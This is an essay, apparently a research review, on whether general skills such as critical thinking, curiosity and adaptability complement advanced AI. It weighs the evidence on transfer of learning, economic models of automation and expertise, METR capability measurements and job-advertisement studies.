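# Which human skills will complement advanced AI, given weak evidence for far transfer

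## The advice to teach general skills and the assumptions behind it

Soft skills, durable skills, human skills and 21st-century skills are overlapping names for abilities such as critical thinking, communication, curiosity and adaptability, which are supposed to help a person in almost any job. As generative AI has spread at work, employers, technology executives and international bodies have urged schools and young people to give these abilities more attention. They reason that nobody can predict the order in which AI will take over specific tasks, but a curious and adaptable person can move to whatever work remains.

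The World Economic Forum's *New Economy Skills* (2025) states the advice most fully. The Forum, the Swiss foundation that runs the annual Davos meeting, groups creative and analytical thinking, resilience, curiosity, empathy and leadership as "human-centric skills" and expects them to gain value as digital technology improves. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an interviewer that whatever specific thing people study, they should also "learn these general skills", and singled out resilience and adaptability (Fore, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reveals his ‘obvious tactical’ career advice*). Factor asked schools to build communication, collaboration and critical thinking into the curriculum from the start, because these stay useful however technology and job titles change (*For a well-prepared workforce, schools must rethink the kinds of skills*, November 2026).

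Others draw different lessons from the same uncertainty. Hess, in *AI Changes NOTHING About What Students Need to Learn*, wants a content-rich academic education. *How not to lose your job to AI*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts learning to deploy AI on real problems first. Gabriel Demombynes, in the World Bank's *How Can We Equip People to Ride the AI Wave*, ranks adaptability above any particular skill set but thinks adaptability depends on literacy and numeracy. The camps overlap a good deal, since Altman's first recommendation in the same interview was to get very good at using AI tools.

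The advice also predates advanced AI. Hess recalls that in 1989 Arnold Packer, a former US assistant secretary of labor, thought it silly for biology pupils to keep dissecting frogs. Packer admired a programme in which students learned about photocopiers and fax machines, because he thought they were really "learning to learn".

### Five premises

A school or a parent who follows the advice is relying on an argument with five premises. Call the skill in question S.

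| Premise | Sections that test it |
|---|---|
| 1. Some human work keeps its value as AI improves. | What it means for a skill to complement AI; What job advertisements and wages show |
| 2. That work needs S. | What job advertisements and wages show; Social skills and the ability to direct AI; Expert knowledge and judgment |
| 3. S is one capability that works across fields. | What transfer of learning is and when it fails; Critical thinking and the knowledge it depends on; Adaptability |
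| 4. Teaching can raise S. | Whether training or schooling raises general mental ability; Critical thinking and the knowledge it depends on; Curiosity and persistence; Social skills and the ability to direct AI |
| 5. The gain lasts and appears in later work. | What transfer of learning is and when it fails; What education can realistically build |

The argument needs all five, but its advocates tend to focus their evidence on the demand for S. Factor, for instance, cites job postings and a survey of workers who save time with AI. Those workers estimated that they lose nearly 40 percent of the time saved to correcting, clarifying or rewriting low-quality output. The survey is a fair reason to think somebody has to catch the mistakes, but it doesn't measure whether a critical-thinking course at fifteen produces an adult who can catch them.

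Economists call a human skill a complement to AI if its value rises when AI becomes better or cheaper, and a substitute if its value falls. 80,000 Hours illustrates both with bank tellers. When cash machines spread in the 1990s, they replaced counting money by hand, and the number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13. But branches became so much cheaper to run that banks opened many more, and total teller employment rose for two decades. Tellers now spent their time talking to customers. Then online banking took over more of the job, and employment has declined since a peak in 2008. So a skill can be a complement at one level of automation and stop being one at the next.

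*New Economy Skills* supports its optimism with a set of ratings. According to these, generative AI could take over only about 13 percent of the tasks tied to empathy, creativity, leadership, curiosity and similar skills, with a human only overseeing. Two language models released in the first half of 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, did the rating, and they scored what AI could do at that time. The ratings are therefore weak evidence for a prediction about a whole working life.

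Whether S works across fields depends on what kind of thing S is. A skill is something a person can do and does better with practice, such as reading an X-ray or chairing a meeting. A trait is a fairly stable tendency to act or feel a certain way, such as asking questions in any setting. Knowledge is the facts, concepts and procedures a person has learned. A general skill is a capability *said* to help in many unrelated fields. The word "said" matters because a single name doesn't prove that there is a single capability. "Critical thinking" can mean a method for checking arguments, a habit of checking them, or enough knowledge of pharmacology to see that a claim about a drug is wrong. If a lawyer who spots a bad clause and a doctor who spots a bad trial are doing two different things, teaching one skill does little to improve the other.

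Psychologists use the term transfer for the effect of learning one thing on learning or performing another. The advice to teach general skills assumes far transfer, which is transfer between fields that share little, such as a school debating club and a job in logistics. *New Economy Skills* says that developing human-centric skills "reinforces capacity across multiple domains", and its evidence is that 51 percent of the courses on the online platform Coursera that teach analytical thinking also cover AI and big data. That shows which topics course designers put together, but not whether a student who learns one gets better at the other. The paper later concedes that effective communication or leadership in one environment "may not translate directly to another".

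Researchers test whether teaching raises S by comparing people who were taught with people who weren't. They report the difference as an effect size, measured in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD would lift a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

If one class takes a creativity course while another carries on as usual, the creativity class may score higher partly because its pupils and teachers expected it to. To guard against this, researchers give an active control group some other plausible activity, so that expectation alone cannot explain a gain. Published results can mislead even when the trials are well run, because journals publish positive results more often than null ones. This publication bias makes the average published effect larger than the true one.

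By these standards the Forum's own evidence on teachability is weak. It comes from BetterUp, a coaching company, which assessed clients when they signed up and again during coaching. Half of them had acquired a given skill after 129 to 245 days, depending on the skill. The calculation excludes clients who left early, and there is no comparison group of similar people without a coach, some of whom would presumably also have improved after half a year in their jobs.

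The last premise is that the skills will last until they are needed. Fade-out is the shrinking of an intervention's effect after the intervention ends, and a school that teaches a twelve-year-old skills for her work at thirty needs the effect to last eighteen years. *New Economy Skills* disputes the label "durable" because people's self-reported levels of these skills dropped during the pandemic and had not returned to their 2019 level by 2025. Self-reports may reflect mood as much as ability, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But if the skills need constant practice, whatever a school adds will last only where later jobs happen to use it.

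### What teaching a skill is worth

A simple accounting rule ties the premises together:

**payoff from teaching a skill = gain on the taught measure × share that carries over to work × value of the skill at work**

The gain is the improvement a trial measures at the end of the course. The share that carries over is the fraction of that gain still present and usable in a different setting years later, so both failed transfer and fade-out lower it. The value at work is the amount an employer pays, or a self-employed person earns, for one more unit of the skill.

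Every number in this example is invented. A year-long course raises pupils' critical-thinking scores by 0.40 SD, and a quarter of that gain carries over to their jobs, which leaves 0.10 SD. If one SD of critical thinking is worth 8 percent of annual pay, the course raises pay by 0.40 × 0.25 × 8 percent, or 0.8 percent. That is 400 dollars a year for someone who earns 50,000.

If the share that carries over is zero, the payoff is zero, even if pupils still gain 0.40 SD on the test and employers still value critical thinking. The payoff is also zero if the course doesn't work (a gain of zero), or if AI comes to do the thinking so cheaply that nobody pays a person for it (a value of zero).

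The rule can also be used to compare broad and narrow skills. Breadth is an advantage only to the extent that the learning carries over to other tasks. A hypothetical course in tax accounting might raise scores by 0.80 SD, with half of that gain carrying over to work because the graduates go on to do tax accounting. If one SD is worth only 4 percent of pay, the payoff is 1.6 percent, twice that of the critical-thinking course, although the skill is worth half as much at work. The order would reverse if, for instance, AI took over most tax accounting and the value of one SD fell below 2 percent of pay.

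Because the payoff is the product of the three terms, someone who overestimates each of them by a factor of two will overestimate the payoff by a factor of eight.

The value term is the easiest to get wrong. It should measure what an extra amount of the skill is worth to someone who was taught it, but wage data usually show the pay gap between people who already differ in the skill. Those people probably also differ in schooling, family background and general mental ability (what tests of reasoning, memory and language measure in common). The value also depends on scarcity. 80,000 Hours includes "hard for others to learn" among its four marks of a skill likely to rise in value, and S would fit that description less well if a programme succeeded in teaching it to everybody. The rule counts only the benefit. A full calculation would subtract the cost of the course and the value of what else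 the pupils could have learned in those hours, and would add any value the skill has outside paid work.

### Worth hiring for, worth teaching

Much of the public evidence for general skills comes from employers describing whom they want to hire. In the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), 67 percent of employers called resilience, flexibility and agility a core skill, and 50 percent said the same of curiosity and lifelong learning. Fore reported that Chris Hyams, then chief executive of the job site Indeed, advised hiring managers to look for "curiosity and an openness". These statements are about a skill's value at work. An employer who selects for curiosity does not need the other two terms, because the applicant is already curious.

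Huxiu's *AI时代企业青睐的六种人才特质* (2026), a Chinese article on six qualities that companies favour in the AI era, includes a start-up founder's hiring list. Curiosity comes first, and he tests for it by asking applicants about the most interesting AI tool they have played with in the past two weeks. He says that nobody can fake curiosity or train it. If he is right, it is well worth hiring for but a poor choice of subject to teach. This is only one founder's impression, though, and researchers have tried to raise curiosity by teaching.

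Employers in the same Forum survey expected a small net decline in the importance of reading, writing and mathematics. That is not a good reason for schools to teach less of them. Employers may take literacy for granted in the people they interview, and a person without it probably couldn't learn most of the other skills on the list.

There is also a middle case, in which people can learn a skill but a classroom is the wrong place to learn it. Niklas Mortensen, a design executive, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Which skills will help people most in an AI-driven future?* (2026) that judgement, critical thinking and curiosity develop on the job, as people write bad first drafts, make mistakes and watch more experienced colleagues critique the result. AI can now produce those first drafts in seconds. On his account, firms automating the jobs in which people used to build general skills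 is a greater danger than schools neglecting those skills.

### What AI can do in December 2026

How much human work keeps its value depends on what AI can do, and that has changed quickly. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the software side with a measure called the time horizon. Its staff time human experts on a large set of tasks, then find the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) compared two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart and found that the horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve (95 percent confidence interval for the newer model: 5.3 to 66 hours). By May, METR warned in *Task-Completion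 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the set had too few tasks hard enough to tell strong models apart. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks.

Progress has been more uneven on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers judged none of the designs useful, and models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers train models largely by rewarding success, which is easy for code and mathematics but hard for choosing a research direction. METR also warns that a time horizon of eight hours does not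 mean a model can do a day of anyone's job. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. The gap between models' performance on tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check is the best current evidence that judgement remains valuable, but it describes the models of late 2026.

Earlier descriptions of what AI can do have aged badly. In 2025, 80,000 Hours put the limit of AI in software engineering at tasks of roughly one hour. For *The Future of Jobs Report 2025*, researchers at Indeed had GPT-4o rate its own capacity to replace people in more than 2,800 skills, and it rated none "very high". Likewise, an experiment in which workers used a model from 2023 is evidence about that model and should be cited with its date. Research on human learning stays valid much longer. If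 a trial in the 1990s found that training students in one subject did nothing for their performance in another, later AI models don't change that finding.

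## What it means for a skill to complement AI

Economists who study automation usually start by breaking a job into tasks. A bookkeeper records transactions, reconciles bank statements, looks for discrepancies and explains the accounts to the owner, and a machine may take over only some of these. Joshua Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026) describes a version of this approach in which machines displace people from some tasks while innovation creates new tasks that people do better.

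The task view lets researchers estimate a job's exposure, meaning the share of its tasks that AI could speed up or perform. A 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues found that about 80 percent of US workers have jobs in which language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks, and about 19 percent have jobs in which they could affect at least half. The paper counted a task as exposed if AI would cut the time it takes by at least half. In the newsletter essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas complains that people who hear that a job is 80 percent exposed picture 80 percent of it disappearing. The estimate doesn't cover what workers do with the time they save, or whether anyone will pay them for it.

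Work that AI can't do doesn't necessarily pay well, though advice about skills often assumes it will. In lecture slides on their paper *Expertise*, David Autor and Neil Thompson (2026), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compare crossing guards, whose work has little exposure to AI, with air traffic controllers, whose work has a lot. The median crossing guard earns $36,370 a year and the median controller $137,380. Nearly any adult can do a crossing guard's job, so guards are easy to replace with other people. Autor and Thompson conclude that expertise earns a premium only if few people have it and it serves a goal that somebody will pay for.

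Demand for the product matters as well. In an example from Imas's essay, a firm has ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each worker becomes able to make ten, and customers still want ten calculators in total, nine workers lose their jobs. If the lower price brings in enough new buyers, the firm hires. Higher productivity leads to more jobs when demand is elastic, meaning that a price cut of 1 percent raises the quantity sold by more than 1 percent. Cheap automation can also help trades that never use it. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that computation has become so cheap that households spend only a tiny part of their budgets on computers and software. They spend many times more on housing, health care or restaurant meals.

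To complement AI, a skill must also be linked to the tasks that AI takes over. A locksmith's work is hard for a chatbot, but a better chatbot doesn't make an hour of the locksmith's time more useful. If a lawyer's good advice depends on somebody first reading ten thousand documents, however, AI that does the reading lowers the cost of producing the advice and makes it easier to sell. Autor made the general claim in 2015, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, that "tasks that cannot be substituted by automation are generally complemented by it". He reasoned that most work needs several inputs at once, so improving one raises the value of the others. The claim holds within a chain of production, so it has little bearing on work like the locksmith's.

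Firms may give AI even some tasks that people do better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, in which a firm can let AI run several neighbouring steps as one chain. The firm may then give AI a step that people do better because it sits in the middle of a chain. In the paper's data, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. In other cases, people keep a task that AI could do because the firm is too small for automation to be worth the money. *AI and Scale* (2026), a study of computer vision, finds that scale explains about 63 percent of the differences between tasks in AI's advantage over people, because training a system is a fixed cost that a large firm can spread over more work. A small workshop may therefore still employ a person to inspect parts by eye, even if AI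 could do it.

### Losing the easy tasks or the hard ones

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) begins with two jobs that computers transformed, accounting clerk and inventory clerk. Between 1980 and 2018 the two jobs changed in opposite directions, even though both had involved a great deal of routine work that software could take over. A simple measure of exposure would have predicted similar outcomes for both.

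| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly wage, 1980 | Real hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that the software left for people. Once it did the basic bookkeeping, accounting clerks spent their time on problems and decisions that call for specialised knowledge. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more. Software took over the more demanding parts of the inventory clerks' job, such as computing prices and checking stock against records. The remaining tasks were counting, weighing and stocking, which many more people could do.

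In their formal model, every expert task has a place on a scale from 0 to 1, and a worker with expertise *e* can do all tasks up to *e* and none above it. An occupation bundles tasks up to some hardest task, φ, together with generic tasks that anybody can do and no machine can. Each worker must do all of the occupation's unautomated tasks. Machines can do every expert task up to a level *I*, which rises over time. A person can therefore work in the occupation only if

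**max(e, I) ≥ φ**

which means that either the worker or the machine must be able to handle the hardest task.

Suppose an occupation's hardest task requires a skill level of 0.6. As machines improve from 0.2 to 0.5, they take over its easier tasks. Each worker produces more and wages rise, but people with skill below 0.6 still can't enter. Once machines pass 0.6, workers no longer need that skill. People move in from other unskilled jobs, and the wage drops at once to the level of unskilled work. Machines can therefore switch suddenly from complementing a skill to substituting for it, even when the technology improves steadily.

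The model makes some strong assumptions: demand for each occupation's output is elastic, total capital is fixed, and expertise has a single ranking, so that a better expert can do everything a lesser one can. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that saturated demand is another plausible reason why the number of accounting clerks fell. If each clerk could keep more books and businesses needed no more bookkeeping, employment would have fallen whatever happened to expertise.

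To test the idea on other jobs, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of which tasks are difficult. They used the words in official job descriptions. Experts coin words for things they deal with often and other people rarely meet, so a task counts as more expert if its description contains words that are rare in ordinary texts and confined to a few subjects. "Elasticity" qualifies because a reader who sees it can guess that the subject is economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in law, medicine and literature, so it indicates less expertise. The word frequencies come from 60,000 samples of school and college reading. In 2018, occupations one standard deviation higher on this measure paid roughly 36 percent more, and much of the relationship remained when Autor and Thompson controlled for workers' education.

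They then compared the tasks listed for 303 occupations in a 1977 US government dictionary with the tasks listed in its successor database in 2018. The two sources rarely word a task the same way, so the 1977 and 2018 descriptions were matched by using a language model to place them in a mathematical space where similar meanings are close together. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in 1977. File clerks, for example, lost the task of operating a keypunch and gained the task of entering data into computer systems.

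When an occupation lost inexpert tasks or gained expert ones, its wages rose relative to other occupations and its employment fell. The reverse changes lowered relative wages and raised employment. Autor and Thompson estimate in their slides that an extra 0.1 SD of required expertise went with wage growth about 1.6 percent higher per decade and employment growth about 7 percent lower. Occupations that gained tasks overall tended to gain both pay and workers. Autor and Thompson interpret extra tasks as increasing demand for an occupation's work, and extra expertise as reducing the supply of people who can do it.

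Occupations might have come to require more expertise for reasons unrelated to automation, so they also estimated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost only its routine tasks. Accounting clerks and payroll clerks earned similar wages in 1980. Removing all routine tasks would have raised the expertise required of accounting clerks by about two standard deviations and lowered that required of payroll clerks by about as much. Across occupations, these predictions from the 1977 task lists matched the direction in which both wages and employment later moved.

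These are averages, and occupations vary widely around them. In the slides, the change in expertise accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in wage growth between occupations and 2 percent of the variation in employment growth. Individual cases can also have other explanations. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson says that satellite navigation made taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets unnecessary, which brought in many more drivers at lower wages. But ride-hailing apps arrived in the same period and would have drawn in drivers anyway.

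The word-based measure would have tended to miss any rise in the value of general skills such as leadership, judgement and critical thinking between 1977 and 2018, because these skills are usually described in common words. Managers are the one broad group in which higher measured expertise went with lower pay, which Autor and Thompson attribute to vague descriptions such as "improve efficiency".

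The study does establish that whether a skill is a complement depends on the job. Keeping accurate records was the easy part of one clerk's work, and computers raised the pay of that clerk, who still had harder tasks to do. The same computers lowered the pay of another clerk, for whom record-keeping was close to the hardest part of the work.

### When every task has to go well

A second line of theory concerns how the tasks in a job depend on one another. In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, the qualities of all the steps multiply, so one bad step ruins the product. Kremer named the model after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although nearly everything else had worked. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, any of which the firm can automate.

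Suppose a job has three tasks, the worker has three hours, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Output is the product of the three qualities, so with an hour on each task it is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine takes over one task and does it at quality 0.8, it does that task worse than the worker did, but the worker now has an hour and a half for each of the other two, and output rises to 0.8 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.8. If the machine takes two tasks, the worker spends all three hours on the last one and output is 0.8 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.92. If it takes all three, output falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512.

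For *n* tasks and *h* hours, with *k* tasks automated at quality θ, the rule is

**output = θᵏ × (h / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ**

and with all *n* tasks automated it is simply θⁿ. The table applies it to better machines.

| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Output, machine quality 0.8 | Output, machine quality 2 | Output, machine quality 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 7.9 |
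| Two | 3 | 1.92 | 12 | 36.8 |
| All three | – | 0.512 | 8 | 42.9 |

The worker becomes dispensable once machine quality exceeds 3, three times the worker's initial quality, because the machine has to outperform a worker who now does only the remaining task. Gans and Goldfarb call this mechanism "focus". They argue that because of it, exposure indices that add up tasks one at a time will overstate how many people AI displaces when tasks depend on one another. Such an index would count this job as two-thirds automated when the worker's output has nearly doubled.

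The last human task is a bottleneck that limits the value of all the other tasks. The worker's contribution is the firm's best output with the worker minus its output without them. In this example, that contribution is 1.4 when machine quality is 0.8, peaks at 4 when quality is 2, then falls to 3.1 at quality 2.5 and to zero at 3. A commenter on Imas's essay described the same pattern for office workers: "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not".

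A skill benefits from focus only if the person can do noticeably better work with more time. The example favors the worker by assuming that quality keeps rising with every extra hour, but many tasks have a ceiling. A nurse who has already checked a dose twice gains little from a third check. If no amount of time could lift the worker's quality above 1.2, automating one task at quality 0.8 would raise output only to 1.15, automating two would lower it to 0.77, and a machine better than 1.2 would make the worker dispensable.

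The number of tasks in a job matters too. Imas's essay contrasts a management consultant, whose work combines seven or eight tasks that depend on one another, with a long-haul truck driver, whose work is mostly driving. The consultant has the higher exposure score, but one successful machine could end the driver's job. Firms also have more reason to invest in that machine. Spending 10 million dollars to automate a task saves a whole salary if that task is the last one in the job done by a human, but only some hours of work if nineteen others remain.

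*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) gives a rough formula for the chance that machines can do a whole job. If machines can do a share β of all tasks, and a job's τ core tasks are drawn at random from all tasks, that chance is β to the power τ. With 90 percent of tasks automated, it is 90 percent for a job with one core task, 43 percent for one with eight and 12 percent for one with twenty. But tasks in a real job tend to resemble each other, so a machine that can do one can often do the next, and jobs with many tasks are less safe than these figures suggest.

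Firms can also change which tasks a job includes. Gans describes a radiologist who reads images and consults with other physicians, while a separate technician handles quality assurance. Once AI reads the images, a hospital could combine consultation and oversight of the AI in one job, which would reward breadth, or split them between two specialists, which would reward depth. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), he models that choice and finds that a job's wage follows its most expert task, however the firm groups the tasks. People planning their education today cannot know which arrangement employers will choose.

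### Why higher output need not mean higher pay

In the worked example, output rises by 92 percent, but that doesn't determine the worker's wage. The firm has to pay for two machines out of the gain. If customers want no more of the product than before, a firm that employed 192 such workers would also need only 100. And as with the inventory clerks, if almost anyone could do the one remaining task equally well, applicants would compete the wage down to what they could earn elsewhere, however much the firm's revenue depended on the task.

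*Digital Abundance Meets Scarce Architects* (2025) models an economy with capital, labour and a third input, B, whose supply adjusts slowly. When B becomes relatively scarce, it limits what the economy can produce and takes a growing share of national income. If B is a human skill, the people who already have it do very well, at least until many others learn it.

Wages can rise even when workers receive a smaller share of output. If the worker in the example received 70 percent of an output of 1 and later 50 percent of an output of 1.92, pay would rise from 0.70 to 0.96. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, wages are highest at a particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If labour's share is above that level, more automation raises wages even as it lowers the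 share.

Gans adds that pay becomes harder to predict when a firm can credibly threaten to automate the whole job. The worker may be contributing more, but the firm's alternative to employing them is also improving.

### Simpler work or scarcer skills

Besides doing a task itself, AI can make the task easier for the person who still does it. For example, a chatbot can help a clerk with poor English draft a good letter. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) calls this simplification and builds it into a model of the whole US labour market, alongside automation (the machine does the task) and augmentation (everybody does it faster). The model includes simplification because in several experiments AI had helped less skilled workers most.

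The workers in the model have five kinds of skill, choose occupations, and learn by doing tasks slightly beyond their current ability. Althoff and Reichardt estimated how skills affect pay from a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979. They then used several language models to rate how far AI could automate, speed up or simplify each task if progress were slow, moderate or rapid.

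In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28 percent. The 90–10 ratio, which compares wages near the top of the distribution with wages near the bottom, falls by 24 percent. Simplification accounts for most of that fall, because it lets less skilled people compete for jobs they couldn't do before. Automation and augmentation account for most of the rise in average wages.

The most relevant result for students is that skills in general earn less than before. Verbal skills lose the most value, while mathematical and manual skills keep much of theirs. Among college majors, engineering, mechanics and architecture gain, while law, political science and philosophy lose. People also end up with fewer skills because they learn less from easier tasks. The drop in the value of verbal skills counts against the advice to study communication and critical thinking, to the extent that those subjects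 train the verbal abilities the model measures.

Nearly all of the forecast gain in average wages depends on an assumption about who uses AI. Less skilled workers have been slower to adopt it, and when Althoff and Reichardt add a cost of adoption to match that pattern, the average wage gain shrinks from 28 percent to 0.3 percent, though the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15 percent. Any errors the language models made in rating AI's abilities would also affect the forecasts, although Althoff and Reichardt report that the ratings agree with independent expert assessments and with the measured effects of AI in experiments.

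Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, also treat AI as a tool that people use, but with a different emphasis. In their first model, workers need specialised expertise to use AI at all. When more people have this expertise, an advance in AI raises productivity more and widens pay gaps less. In their second model, AI tools change which tasks people can do with their other skills, and workers choose tasks in response to wages. Productivity then depends especially on the tasks that few people can do, because these limit overall output. Inequality depends on how many workers end up in a narrow set of tasks.

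The two papers have different implications for education. If simplification dominates, an extra year spent on verbal skill is worth less than it used to be, and a cheap course that gets hesitant workers to use AI could be worth more. If thinly staffed tasks are what limit the economy, the benefit comes from preparing people for those tasks, which may require higher-order skills unrelated to AI. If schools all taught the same fashionable skill, their graduates could crowd into the same tasks. Both papers support teaching people to use AI, but neither tests whether a higher-order skill learned in one setting works in another, so they can't show that a general course would relieve a bottleneck.

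Althoff and Reichardt's simplification closely resembles what happened to the inventory clerks, and a skill behind a bottleneck resembles what remained of the accounting clerks' work. AI will probably produce each outcome in some occupations. Experiments with novices and experts and studies of job advertisements provide some evidence of how often each occurs.

### If AI could do every task

All these theories assume that people can do something machines cannot do, or cannot yet do as well. Pascual Restrepo (2025) drops that assumption in *We Won't be Missed*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to perform every kind of valuable work, including physical work done through machines, with a finite amount of computing power (compute). He then asks what happens to wages as compute grows without limit.

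A common reply to fears about such a world is comparative advantage. David Ricardo, the nineteenth-century economist, showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because the better country's time is limited. By analogy, AI would concentrate on the work where its lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. Restrepo accepts that people would still have work, but denies that they could keep a monopoly on anything essential. If they did, the supply of that work would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and it would become worthwhile to direct some compute to it. Restrepo notes that Ricardo's argument does not require a very large country to specialise completely.

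Restrepo uses "bottleneck work" to mean work that growth cannot do without, which likely includes energy, logistics and science. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may continue to do some of it alongside them. A person's work is then worth the compute it saves. For example, if replacing an hour of a nurse's work took compute that could otherwise produce $40 of output (an invented figure), an employer would pay the nurse up to $40 for that hour. If a better algorithm halved the compute required, that maximum would fall to $20.

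So in this limit a skill has value because computing power is scarce and it takes a lot of it to imitate the skill. Compute could stay scarce for some time. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and, as of 2023, about 10²¹ for all the world's computers. On those figures, eight billion brains together had at least 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. But compute can grow faster than the population, so labour's share of income goes to zero while wages stay positive.

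Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn no less than before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy must pay them at least as much. The argument requires labour and compute to be the only scarce inputs. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object in their reply, *Discussion*, that materials such as rare earths may also limit output. Restrepo concedes that a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for such resources. Thompson and colleagues add that today's economy is already partly automated, so a comparison with a world without AI doesn't show that today's workers would gain from further automation. If the owners of AI systems acquired overwhelming political power, wages might not follow the value of people's work at all.

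Some services might remain human because buyers want them from a person. Restrepo doubts that this holds for many. He imagines an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, is available at any hour and never tires, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human one. He argues that enough extra compute can make up for the missing human touch. Thompson and colleagues offer sport as a counterexample, because spectators pay partly to see humans struggle, which no amount of compute can supply.

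Sport is a good but narrow counterexample. Most spectators want to watch the best players, so even a strong preference for human athletes supports few careers. Restrepo does expect hospitality, live performance and similar work to stay largely with people, since growth can continue without more of it and machines may be costly to use there. In his model, this "supplementary" work pays less than it would cost to automate, because otherwise firms would automate it. A preference for human service may therefore preserve many jobs without making them well paid. Pay could exceed that cost only where buyers would refuse a machine at any price, and even then it would depend on how many people offered the service.

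The economy may take a long time to approach this limit. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, in which people remain cheaper for many tasks for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year. *AI and Scale* projects that automation with the same technology will spread much faster, reaching firms that employ 60 percent of workers by 2035.

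In Restrepo's account of the transition, wages adjust gradually if compute limits automation. If the limit is instead the lack of better algorithms, people whose tasks machines can't yet do may earn a large premium, which disappears when the last of those tasks is automated. How long a person keeps the premium depends on how many kinds of work their skill covers, since someone who can move to another unautomated task can avoid the drop for a while. Restrepo's model allows skills to range from one that fits a single task to one that fits every task, and it takes the breadth of each skill as given.

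## What job advertisements and wages show

Much of the data on which skills employers want more of as AI spreads comes from online job advertisements. Companies such as Lightcast collect ads from tens of thousands of websites, remove duplicates and extract the skills each ad lists. Researchers then sort the skills into groups and calculate the share of ads that list at least one skill from each group. If a group's share rises, they infer that demand for those skills has risen.

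### What an advertised word can tell us

When "resilience" appears in a job ad, somebody at the firm thought it worth including. If the word becomes more common in ads for one occupation but not for others, the work in that occupation may be changing. But the ad doesn't show what the firm means by resilience, which could be recovering from setbacks, staying polite to angry customers or putting up with long hours. It also doesn't show whether interviewers test for resilience, whether the person hired has it, or whether the firm would pay extra for it.

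Ads also leave out many jobs and skills. Green (2024) points out in *Artificial intelligence and the changing demand for skills in the labour market* that employers fill some jobs by word of mouth, so online ads over-represent high-skilled work. Employers rarely mention skills they take for granted, such as literacy.

The share of job ads that mention a skill can change even if no employer asks for anything new. In an invented example, half of all ads are for nurses and half are for data-entry clerks. Communication is mentioned in 60 percent of the nursing ads and 20 percent of the data-entry ads, so 40 percent of all ads mention it. If employers then post half as many data-entry ads, that share rises to 47 percent.

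Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to identify the tasks in 9.4 million US job ads and judge which of them generative AI could substantially speed up. From the third quarter of 2023, the ads contained less of this work. They attribute 52 percent of the decline to employers advertising different jobs, 39 percent to changes in the tasks listed for similar jobs, and the rest to the two happening together.

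### Demand inside and outside AI jobs

*Complement or substitute?* (Mäkelä and Stephany, 2024) is the study most often cited for the claim that AI raises demand for human skills. Mäkelä and Stephany analysed about 12 million US job ads from 2018 to 2023 and found similar results when they repeated part of the analysis for the United Kingdom and Australia.

The researchers distinguish "internal" effects, in jobs that explicitly require AI skills, from "external" effects on other jobs in the same occupation, industry or region. An ad for a machine learning engineer is used to measure internal effects, and an ad for a salesperson in an industry hiring many such engineers is used to measure external ones. Before looking at the ads, the researchers drew on earlier research to choose 71 complementary skills, in groups such as analytical thinking, ethics, digital literacy, and resilience and agility.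 Another 18, including customer service and basic data skills, count as substitutable.

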